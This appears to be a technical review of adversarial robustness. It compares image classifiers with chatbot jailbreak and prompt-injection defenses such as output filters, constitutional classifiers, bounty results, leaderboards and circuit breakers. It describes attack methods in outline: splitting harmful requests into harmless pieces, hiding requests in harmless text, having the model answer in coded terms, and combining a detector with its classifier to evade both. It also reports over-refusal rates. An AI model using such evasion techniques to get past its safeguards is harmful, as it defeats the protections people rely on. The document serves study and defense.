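### Early generative classifiers under attack

In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018) built generative classifiers from variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it. They used MNIST digits and the airplane and frog classes of CIFAR-10. They attacked the classifiers with white-box methods, including projected gradient descent.

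On the airplanes and frogs, the attacks started from 1,577 images that every model had classified correctly. With a perturbation bound of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13/255, four generative designs labeled between 67.3% and 83.9% correctly. At 0.1, the best design scored 65.6% and the others no more than 26%. A momentum variant of the attack reduced the best score to 37.6%, so projected gradient descent had fallen well short of finding the worst case. The generative designs were still generally more robust than the discriminative ones.

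Li, Bradshaw and Sharma also checked for gradient masking. Attacks that didn't use the model's gradients did worse than those that did, which is the opposite of what masking usually produces. A more basic problem was that two of the fully generative designs scored below 50% on unaltered images from all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The team reached about 90% by applying generative classifiers to features from an ordinary discriminative network. These hybrids were more robust than that network, but their results don't isolate the effect of generative training.

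*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) explains the low accuracy of generative classifiers by counting bits. The paper's models needed about 3.5 bits for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, or nearly 11,000 bits per picture. Knowing which of the ten classes a picture belongs to saves at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. A model trained to give images high probability therefore loses almost nothing by ignoring the label. The basic model reached only 56.8% accuracy, and raising that to about 84% required giving the label extra weight in training.

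They combined these classifiers with a detector that rejected any image to which the model assigned too low a probability. The detector also rejected about a fifth of real CIFAR-10 test images. A gradient-based attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector succeeded on at most 6% of CIFAR-10 images. They then tried a boundary attack, which needs no gradients. It starts from a real image of the wrong class and moves toward the original image while keeping the wrong label and staying above the detector's threshold.

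The boundary attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image within a Euclidean distance of 33/255. If a change of that size were spread evenly over the image, each color value would change by about 0.6 of one 8-bit step. On MNIST, the attack never succeeded, even at a distance of 1.5.

Fetaya and colleagues traced the difference to the space between classes. Their model usually assigned low probability to blends of two digits. But blends of two CIFAR-10 pictures all passed the detector and were, on average, slightly more probable under the model than real photographs. The same thing happened when they placed MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds, even though the classifier still identified 98% of the digits. The backgrounds gave the model a lot to learn that was unrelated to the label.

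The gain therefore held on MNIST but disappeared on CIFAR-10, at least for these models. Fetaya and colleagues note that Li, Bradshaw and Sharma had not tried the boundary attack. The two teams used different kinds of generative model, so the result casts doubt on the earlier gains on natural images but does not directly refute them.

### Diffusion models as classifiers

Diffusion models revived the idea. They generate images by learning to remove random noise, and a conditional one does so for a named class. To classify an image $x$, a program adds noise $z$ to produce $x_t$, where $t$ sets the amount, and has the model predict the noise once for each label. It chooses the label with the smallest average error:

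$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \; \mathbb{E}_{z,t}\big[\,w_t\,\|z_\theta(x_t, t, y) - z\|_2^2\,\big].$$

Here $z_\theta$ is the model's prediction and $w_t$ is the weight for noise level $t$. The error approximates how improbable the image is given the label, so the formula applies Bayes' rule with equal prior probability for every label.

*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 512 CIFAR-10 images using AutoAttack, with gradients adapted to the defense. Some versions of the defense first altered the image by up to 8/255, without using a label, to make it more probable under the diffusion model, which can undo part of an attack.

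| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| JEM, an earlier generative classifier | 92.90% | 8.20% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% |
| Adversarially trained network | 93.36% | 70.90% |
| Cleanup, then discriminative network | 87.89% | 71.68% |
| Cleanup, then diffusion classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% |

Without adversarial training, the diffusion classifier reached 35.94%, a large gain over ordinary networks, which score zero on this test. But most of the 75.67% comes from cleanup, since a discriminative network with the same cleanup scored only four points lower, a difference of about 20 images.

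The 75.67% also depends on how well the attack handled the cleanup. Computing exact gradients through all five cleanup steps took too much memory, so Chen and colleagues used an approximation that ignores the cleanup. With a single cleanup step, they could test both methods, and the results were almost identical, at 69.92% with the approximation and 69.53% with the exact gradient. This supports the approximation but leaves the full five-step defense less well tested. Their own stronger attack had lowered an earlier diffusion-based cleanup defense from 71.29% to 44.53%, and nobody else seems to have published an attack on their complete defense. The 75.67% also isn't directly comparable with the results on RobustBench's leaderboard, which excludes defenses of this kind.

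A different attack, which slightly bends the image, did not change the plain diffusion classifier's accuracy of 93.55%. The same attack reduced the accuracy of four adversarially trained networks to between 2.93% and 5.27%, and that of a fifth, trained with a variant called perceptual adversarial training, to 39.65%. The diffusion classifier may be robust to such distortions, but an attack that changes no labels may also be failing to find the images that the classifier would mislabel.

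Chen and colleagues also calculated that an ideal diffusion classifier would have 100% robust accuracy. Their ideal model has the lowest possible error on the training and test images together, so it can in effect compare each altered test image with the original. The calculation is therefore little evidence of how robust a diffusion classifier would be on images outside those two sets.

Other results are harder to compare. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports 79.52% under AutoAttack for a classifier made from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, with no further training. That is more than twice the score of Chen's plain diffusion classifier, but a larger model or a weaker attack might explain some of the difference. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024), a follow-up to Chen's work, avoids doubt about attack strength by proving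 certified radii for diffusion classifiers.

Using the diffusion model only as a source of features takes less compute. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trained small discriminative classifiers on the internal representations of a fixed diffusion model, which is closer to how developers adapt pretrained language models. This seemed to provide robustness without adversarial training, and one version had a reported robust accuracy of 46.0%. But that version added random noise to each image, which made the gradients used to attack it unreliable. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) averaged the gradients over many noise samples, and the robust accuracy fell to 17.3%.

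Huang and colleagues still found the representations useful. With the noise held fixed, a simple classifier trained on them resisted very small perturbations better than an ordinary network. When they adversarially trained a separate network, encouraging its representations to resemble the diffusion model's raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 63.35% to 64.09%. Accuracy fell to 62.62% when the representations came instead from a network of the same design trained to label noisy images. Generative training therefore provided a benefit that noise alone did not, but only of about 1.5 percentage points.

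Generative training may matter more when perturbations are larger than those used in adversarial training. *Generative Robust Classification* (Yin, 2022) compared adversarially trained generative and discriminative classifiers of similar capacity. The two performed about equally well on clean images and under perturbations of limited size, but the generative classifier did much better when perturbations exceeded the size used in training.

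### What carries over to text

Li, Kumar and Pathak trained small language models from scratch to recognize toxic comments, changing the training objective but keeping the architecture and number of parameters the same. They measured accuracy on the group of comments where each model did worst, which shows how much the model relies on misleading cues. The comparison was well controlled but did not include an attacker.

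| What the model learned to predict | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| The label, given the text | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| The text, then the label given the text | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| The text, given the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The model in the second row is closest to a chatbot, which also learns to predict text and then answers after reading it. Learning to predict the text made no difference. Only putting the label first helped, and it lowered overall accuracy by almost 12 points. These were small models trained on one dataset, so pretraining on a large part of the internet might still help.

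Li, Kumar and Pathak found the same advantage for generative classifiers on four image datasets. In one, birds tended to appear against particular backgrounds, and worst-group accuracy rose from 32.2% with ordinary training to 79.4% with a generative classifier. But all these tests used natural changes in the data. As they note, earlier work found that robustness to attacks doesn't carry over to natural changes, so there is little reason to assume that robustness to natural changes carries over to attacks.

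Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, tested text classifiers on nine datasets by replacing a growing share of tokens with random ones until each model's score had fallen by 10%. With 12-layer models, a discriminative classifier reached that point when 32.2% of the tokens were random. A generative model given the label before the text reached it at 28.9%, and one given the text first, as a chatbot is, reached it at 22.2%. A text diffusion model, which learns to restore missing tokens, tolerated the most random tokens, at 35.6%. Random replacements are much weaker than ones an attacker chooses, so these results are weak evidence about attacks, but they show that being generative doesn't by itself make a text model resistant to altered input.

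Pretraining on text isn't enough to prevent attacks on classifiers either. By replacing or inserting a few words, *BAE* (2020) reduced the accuracy of a classifier fine-tuned from BERT, an early pretrained language model, by over 80% on some datasets. This may be partly because developers usually adapt the model by attaching a new output layer for the labels. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) instead keeps the task the model learned in pretraining, by adding an unfinished sentence such as "This movie is" and having the model fill in a word that stands for a label. It tests this method against substituted synonyms and characters, a much narrower threat model than letting the attacker choose any tokens.

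The non-robust features account could apply to refusals as well. Learning to refuse harmful prompts is a discriminative task, and safety training uses far less data than pretraining. The training objective doesn't prevent the model from relying on surface cues that usually accompany harmful requests. If models trained on similar data learn similar cues, this might help explain why some GCG strings transfer between them. Nobody seems to have repeated the relabeling experiment with prompts and refusals, so this remains a guess.

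Researchers have tried generative methods for robust text classification. *ROIC-DM* (2024), for example, uses a diffusion model. But no published experiment seems to change only the direction of prediction in a text classifier and then run an adaptive attack on both versions. The experiment would be fairly easy, because one pretrained language model can already classify in either direction. Researchers could run GCG against both versions on a task such as spam filtering, with the same number of added tokens and the same compute.

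## What counts as a failure, and whether it can be detected

Image classifiers and chatbots also differ in what counts as a mistake. Whether a label is wrong depends on the picture, but instructions for making a weapon are unwanted whatever the prompt. Rando and colleagues call this a shift from input-dependent to input-independent constraints.

Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the output and $c(x)$ the correct label for an image. The classifier fails when

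$$y \neq c(x).$$

Now let $H$ be the set of all texts that the developer never wants the model to write. A jailbreak succeeds when

$$y \in H.$$

The second condition doesn't contain $x$, which helps the defender in one way and the attacker in another.

### What each side gains

A program that recognizes the texts in $H$ can check each answer before the user sees it and replace any that is in $H$ with a refusal, even if nobody has seen that kind of jailbreak before. A refusal is never in $H$, so it is always safe. Image classifiers have no label that is right for every picture. A developer can let a classifier reject pictures, but a car that rejects a camera image still has to decide whether to brake. A chatbot does little harm by refusing a suspicious request. The people affected are mainly those whose harmless requests it refuses by mistake, which researchers call over-refusal.

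The attacker has more freedom when $H$ is fixed, because there is no $c(x)$ to preserve. The attacker may even change the model. Retraining an image classifier until it makes mistakes would be a trivial attack, as Rando and colleagues point out, but someone who retrains an open chatbot to comply with harmful requests still gets the harmful text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of leading models for the British government. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that cheap techniques remove refusal training from models with public weights, and that attackers can switch off any separate filter. The defender therefore keeps its advantage only while the developer runs the model.

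Even $H$ isn't entirely independent of the input. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The output is in $H$, but the user has learned nothing. A better definition of harm would compare what the user knows before and after the answer, which again depends on $x$.

### Where other tasks fall

| Task | What decides whether the output is a failure | What limits the attacker |
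|---|---|---|
| Image labeling | What the picture shows | The picture must keep its true label |
| Spam filtering | Whether the message is spam | The message must still work on its reader |
| Jailbreak | Mostly the output itself | Almost nothing |
| Prompt injection | What the user asked for | The attacker writes only part of the input |

Spam filtering is similar to image labeling in that the answer alone can't reveal a failure, because "not spam" is the right answer for most messages. A spammer can rewrite the whole message, which is more freedom than an image attacker has, but still has to use it to sell something.

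Prompt injection resembles a jailbreak in its methods and an image attack in what counts as failure. If $u$ is the user's request and $A(u)$ is the set of actions that would serve it, an agent fails when

$$y \notin A(u).$$

Forwarding a contract to an outside address is right if the user asked for it, but theft if the instruction came from a web page. A filter that is given only the action can't distinguish the two cases. The attacker usually can't alter the user's request $u$, so a filter can compare the action with a clean copy of the request. An image classifier's defender lacks this advantage because the classifier receives only the altered picture. But requests are often vague, and when a user tells an agent to deal with the morning's email, it's unclear which actions they have authorized. Some actions, such as sending a password to a stranger, are unwanted under almost any request,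 so a filter can block them without knowing $u$.

Jailbreaks vary in the same way. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) points out that the same tool can protect a network or break into one, and that most people who ask for security help are defenders. Whether a program that looks for weaknesses is harmful depends on who owns the network, and that information may be missing from both the prompt and the answer. AISI suggests that misuse may be easier to defend against without blocking useful work in fields with fewer harmless applications. Biological weapons are therefore near the input-independent end of the scale, and hacking is nearer the middle.

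### Detectors for adversarial images

Vision researchers have also tried to reject adversarial inputs. After many failed attempts to make classifiers label adversarial images correctly, several teams tried to detect these images instead, which seemed easier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors. They considered an attacker who didn't know about the detector, one who had its parameters, and one who knew only its type and training method.

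Some detectors worked well against attacks that were not designed to evade them. One, a digit classifier retrained with an extra category for adversarial images, caught 98.5% of these attacks. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the retrained classifier directly and got it to output a wrong digit, rather than the extra category, every time. The average Euclidean distance from the original image rose from 2.05 to 2.26, so the attack needed changes only about 10% larger than without the detector.

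When the detector was a separate network, they combined it with the classifier into a single function with $N+1$ outputs, where $N$ is the number of labels:

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & i \leq N \\ (Z_D(x)+1)\,\max_j Z_F(x)_j & i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

Here $Z_F(x)_i$ is the classifier's score for label $i$, and $Z_D(x)$ is the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the image. As long as the classifier's top score is positive, the extra output scores highest when the image is flagged and below the top label when it isn't. An ordinary attack that makes $G$ choose a wrong label therefore fools both the classifier and the detector, and it succeeded on every image.

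The best of the ten detectors ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged images whose scores varied. It still caught 60% of the adversarial images from Carlini and Wagner's first attack that used knowledge of the detector. A tester who stopped there would have reported that the defense partly worked, but a better loss function raised the attack's success rate to 98%. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed about five times as much distortion as before, but people still couldn't see the changes.

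Against a fully informed attacker, five of the detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Detectors that were neural networks did worst. Another detector tested whether the network's internal representation of an image was typical of its assigned class, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarial version scored as more typical than the original 80% of the time. Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers knew of no intrinsic property that separates adversarial images from ordinary ones.

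### Why detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

Tramèr (2021) found a general reason to distrust such detectors. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, he proved that anyone with a robust detector could turn it into a robust classifier that tolerates changes half as large.

Take a detector $f$ that either labels an image or rejects it. Suppose it gives a clean image $x$ the correct label $y$, and that for every image within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, it either answers $y$ or rejects. The new classifier receives an altered image $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$. If $f$ accepts $\hat{x}$, the classifier uses that label. If $f$ rejects it, the classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that $f$ accepts and uses its label. The search can't come up empty, because $x$ itself is in range. Any accepted image $x'$ that it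 finds satisfies

$$d(x, x') \leq d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \leq \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon,$$

so $f$ must have labeled it $y$. Engineers use the same argument for error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

The reverse also holds. A classifier robust to changes of $\epsilon/2$ yields a detector robust to changes of $\epsilon$. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any image within $\epsilon/2$ of it. The option to reject therefore at most doubles the distance a defense can cover. If the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench really has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255, a detector built from it would have at least that robust accuracy at 16/255, but it would reject or mislabel up to 26.29% of unaltered images.

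The result requires the detector to be accurate on clean images, since otherwise it could reject everything. It also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which the first step in the formula above uses. Tramèr notes that the size of an adversarial patch (a visible sticker that the attacker places in the scene) does not obey it. The search may take far too long to run, so the construction is not a practical defense.

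Tramèr uses this conversion of a detector into a classifier to test whether claims of robust detection are plausible. Building the classifier needs no extra training data, and the evidence in 2021 suggested that lack of data limited robust classifiers more than lack of computation. A claim of robust detection should therefore be about as surprising as the matching claim of robust classification. One CIFAR-10 detector claimed 75% robust accuracy at a Euclidean distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45. The best known classifier had 30% at that distance. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed, and most of their developers had tested them only against fixed attacks. Longer reasoning and diffusion classifiers have since gained some robustness from extra computation at test time, so the premise about computation looks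 less secure, but claims for detectors that nobody attacked properly remain unsupported.

### Whether the result limits output filters

Tramèr's theorem doesn't apply directly to a filter that looks for harmful answers. A jailbreak doesn't have to stay close to an original prompt, so there is no perturbation bound $\epsilon$ to halve. In vision, a system that rejects an input still has to recover the correct label, which is the harder task and the one the theorem addresses. A text generator has no such task left once the filter rejects a harmful answer, because refusing was the correct response.

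The argument that a robust detector can be converted into a robust classifier does apply to text classifiers under a suitable bound. Edit distance, the smallest number of tokens someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another, obeys the triangle inequality. So a spam filter that rejected or correctly labeled every message within ten edits of a clean one could in principle be converted into a filter that correctly labels every message within five. The same would hold for an agent that rejects tampered documents, if we consider its action instead of a label. But real prompt injections can add hundreds of tokens, and a bound that large also includes legitimate documents for which a different action is correct.

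The theorem doesn't cover output filters, so it gives no evidence that they work. A filter has to classify texts as harmful or harmless, and it can be wrong. The attacker wants an answer that the filter accepts but that still contains the harmful information. That answer must stay close in meaning to what the attacker wanted, which restores some of the limits of the image case. Researchers have no agreed measure of closeness in meaning, so they have had to find out by experiment how hard such answers are to obtain.

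### Anthropic's filters

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built filters for Anthropic's Claude models. They began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of school chemistry and prohibits help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers of each kind, and the team translated them, paraphrased them and rewrote them in known jailbreak styles. They then trained two language models on this text. One reads the prompt. The other reads the answer as the chatbot writes it, estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

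To test a first version, the team invited 405 people to a bounty program and estimates that 183 actively participated. The team offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It estimates from usage logs that testers spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). An automatic grader compared each answer with those of an unguarded model. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half as much detail as the unguarded model gave. Nine contained more than six answers that met that standard, and none contained more than five in full detail.

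This version would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic couldn't have used it. The team then trained cheaper filters for chemical weapons alone. These increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They blocked 95% of the jailbreak attempts in a held-out set, while the model without filters blocked 14%. People spent thousands of hours attacking the first system, whereas the second was tested on a fixed set of attacks.

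Later tests did find universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to a two-filter system of the older design. The paper counts a vulnerability as high-risk if it gets the system to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight, and testers took 27 hours on average to find one of these.

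Some attacks scattered a request among harmless material so that the input filter missed it. Others made the chatbot answer in substitute terms that only a reader of the prompt could understand. The second kind undermines the argument that harm is visible in the output, because the answer's meaning depends on $x$ and the answer by itself isn't in $H$. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the input filter and the output-only filter with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. Their next two designs used less compute.

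| Design | Compute, relative to the two-filter system | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| One filter for prompt and answer | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a filter | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

In the last design, a probe on the chatbot's own activations screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate language model. This design uses about a fortieth as much computation as the single filter. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on it. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no method that made the chatbot answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

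The savings in compute are much clearer than the gain in robustness. At the two-filter system's rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. If the discoveries are independent, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. At the rate of the second or third design, they would find that few about half the time, so this test can't show that the last design is more robust than those two. The questions and payments also changed between tests. The paid testers found no universal jailbreaks for the third design, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty program found some using automated tools and a lot of effort.

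Even a successful attack can make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer, using difficult but harmless science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without the attacks, 49% under one and 32.3% under the other. Filters can therefore reduce harm by making the attacker accept worse answers, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise would reduce accuracy less.

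### How long deployed systems hold out

The rise from 10 minutes to over 7 hours that Davies described came from two AISI tests on requests about biological misuse. A publicly known method worked in the first test, but the experts had to develop a new one for the second. AISI warns that the tests measured compliance, not whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them.

The improvement is very uneven. Davies reported that one model took about 5 hours to break on biological requests and about 10 minutes on other harmful ones. Across different companies' latest models, the times ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. General ability explains little of this variation. In a public competition, AISI found almost no correlation between a model's score on a science test and its resistance to attack, with an $R^2$ of 0.097. A company's effort on safeguards seemed to matter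 far more. Developers can build defenses on input-independence, but it provides little protection without that effort.

FAR.AI's leaderboard shows the same unevenness. Its tests combined 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by experts (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

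| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert-chosen | Estimated cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The last two costs, from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, are lower limits. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks work. But the techniques can be combined in over 100 million ways, so as many as 300,000 working combinations could remain. Timm and colleagues also excluded methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers.

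That exclusion probably matters a great deal. The same tests found no universal jailbreak for the earlier GPT-5.5, but AISI's experts found one that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards between the two tests, but experts who can adapt are also much stronger attackers than a fixed list. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's team got hacking advice from the newest ChatGPT in about six hours, which may be the same work.

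Filters seem to account for much of the best systems' resistance. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in the company's own hacking jailbreak tests, even though FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for it. The tests differ, but OpenAI had added classifiers on GPT-5.6's activations, which could have stopped attacks that the model itself didn't refuse. OpenAI also improved the refusal training for the next model, GPT-6 Astra, which refused 91.5%.

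### Over-refusal

Any filter can stop more attacks if its developer lowers the threshold, but it will also refuse more requests by mistake. Anthropic's first version, with its 44% refusal rate, shows how common such mistakes can become. A block rate is therefore hard to interpret without the refusal rate. Carlini and Wagner similarly asked developers of image detectors to report how often their detectors flagged ordinary pictures.

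Because attackers are rare, most refusals can be mistakes even when the refusal rate is low. A filter that refuses 0.05% of a million requests refuses 500. If only ten of the million came from attackers, at least 490 of those refusals would be mistakes. These mistakes would mainly affect people working near the prohibited subject. Sharma and colleagues saw refusals increase more on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged more harmless science questions than their other filters did.

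Many requests about hacking are harmless, so Oathout and colleagues also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. On 1,849 misuse prompts, they found that the leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer 44% of the time, compared with less than 16% for every closed frontier model and less than 1% for the best two. Those figures don't measure how often the same models refused to help defenders. Developers can sometimes improve on both measures at once. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. Better training can therefore reduce the trade-off, but it can't remove it where the same answer helps both defenders and attackers.

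### Harm in harmless pieces

A more basic objection is that harm may not lie in any single output. Rando and colleagues point out that a user can break a prohibited request into individually harmless questions. No single answer would then be in $H$, but the answers together would contain what the user wanted. A filter that checks one answer at a time can't catch this, however accurate it is. One that checks a user's whole history might, and OpenAI says it has improved its safeguards' handling of context across conversations. But users can open several accounts or take some of the questions to another company's model.

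Sharma and colleagues' testers used both splitting and innocent rewording. The two main strategies in the testers' best reports were rewording and obtaining very long answers that happened to match many of the grader's points. Sharma and colleagues therefore think many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores indicate. On a sample of the testers' prompts, even a model with no safety training gave answers counted as harmful only about 16% of the time, because the testers had changed the questions so much. Refusal training lowered this to 14%, an input filter to 2% and both filters to 0.5%.

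They argue that incomplete answers still protect against long technical projects. Their most successful tester got full detail on six of the ten questions. Suppose that a project has ten steps, that an attacker has a 60% chance of a full answer for each, and that missing one ruins the project. The chance of getting all ten is then

$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006,$$

or 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't fill a gap from a textbook or a less guarded model, so the real protection is probably weaker. Sharma and colleagues offer their own version of the calculation only as an illustration.

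### Filters as classifiers

A filter is a text classifier, and whether its output is wrong depends on the input. "Harmless" is the right answer for most texts, so nobody can check a filter's output by itself, the way the filter checks the chatbot's. A second filter checking the first would have the same problem. Sharma and colleagues found that filters caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms when they were larger or trained on more varied data, but adversarial training has also steadily improved image classifiers without making them secure.

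If a filter reads only the chatbot's output, an attacker can influence the filter's input only through the chatbot. A filter that also reads the prompt can decode disguised answers, but the attacker writes part of its input directly. A filter may also be a weaker model than the chatbot it guards. AISI warns that an attacker could then converse with the chatbot in a language or encoding that the filter doesn't understand, so a more capable chatbot may be easier to attack if its filter doesn't improve as well.

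Automatic grading can hide such errors. If a language model judges whether answers are harmful and the filter resembles that judge, both will tend to miss the same harmful answers. Rando and colleagues warn that such a defense can get a nearly perfect score and still fail on the answers the judge gets wrong.

The tests of image detectors and text filters also gave attackers different amounts of information. Carlini and Wagner's strongest attacker had the detector's weights and could follow its gradient. Anthropic described its system to the bounty testers but didn't give them the weights, so they had to learn from its responses. Some of the filters' apparent advantage over image detectors may come from this secrecy, though Carlini and Wagner could also defeat image detectors without the weights, by training a substitute and attacking that. A company that runs its own filter can keep the weights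 secret, limit how many attempts each user gets and ban accounts that keep triggering it. These measures protect the filter, but they would also protect an image classifier behind the same kind of service.

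## Defenses that act on internal representations

The filters described so far classify text, but a developer who runs the model can also read and change the activations that produce its output. If these activations are similar whenever the model gives a harmful answer, whatever the prompt, a defense that acts on them doesn't have to recognize the prompt. Circuit breakers, the method behind much of the optimism about language models, rely on this idea.

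### How circuit breakers work

Zou and colleagues take a chatbot that already refuses some harmful requests and train it a little further on two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers written by a language model without safety training. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous.

This training is harder to apply to chatbots that refuse well, because a harmful request activates the refusal rather than the process that would write a harmful answer. For these models, Zou and colleagues removed the requests from the set of harmful examples and kept only the answers. They also added refusals to the retain set so that training would preserve them.

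The training program keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. Let $h_0(x)$ be the frozen copy's representation of a text $x$ at some inner layer, and $h(x)$ the representation in the model being trained. For a harmful text $x_s$ and a retained text $x_r$, the two losses are

$$L_s = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{h(x_s)\cdot h_0(x_s)}{\|h(x_s)\|\,\|h_0(x_s)\|}\right), \qquad L_r = \|h(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\|_2.$$

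The fraction in $L_s$ is the cosine of the angle between the new and old representations. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Lowering $L_s$ turns the representation of harmful text away from its old direction, and the maximum with zero stops it at a right angle. $L_r$ is how far the representation of a harmless text has moved, so lowering it holds those representations in place.

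At step $t$ of $T$, the program minimizes

$$L = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right)L_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_r,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. Nearly all the weight is on $L_s$ at first, when the two models are still identical, and the weights are equal by the end. Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 and trained small added matrices in the layers up to the 20th. The whole procedure took 150 steps, or 20 minutes on one processor.

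The later layers don't change. When the model starts to process harmful text, these layers receive vectors unlike those they were trained to work with, and the model produces nonsense or a refusal. In one test, Zou and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open model from Meta, the opening words of a harmful answer. From layer 10 upward, the representations moved away from the original model's before the model had written any words of its own.

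Neither loss includes an attack. Adversarial training has to search for attacks during training, and it protects best against the kinds it finds. Circuit breakers instead need examples of unwanted answers, which a developer can list more easily than every prompt that might lead to them. Zou and colleagues add that an answer takes many steps to generate, so an attacker has to keep control of the model throughout. The argument depends on a harmful answer having recognizable activations however the model words it, which is less certain when an attacker makes the model answer in code or use substitute terms.

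### Results on text, images and tools

The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. A language model judged the answers, and people checked its judgments. Mistral is the small open model whose results appeared at the start. PAIR uses a second language model to reword the request repeatedly. The last two attacks directly change the model's embeddings or inner activations, which someone who can only type prompts cannot do.

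| Attack | Mistral, ordinary refusal training | Mistral, adversarially trained | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama 3, ordinary refusal training | Llama 3, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Answer's opening supplied | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
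| Optimized embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Altered activations | 73.7% | 30.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten conditions | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The Mistral model that was adversarially trained against GCG did better than circuit breakers against that attack and translated requests, but worse in the other eight conditions. Adversarially trained image classifiers have a similar weakness when the change is fog instead of small pixel perturbations.

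Circuit breakers barely affected ordinary ability. Mistral's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.60 to 7.53, while the adversarially trained version scored 6.00. That version had also received different chat training, so adversarial training may not account for the whole drop.

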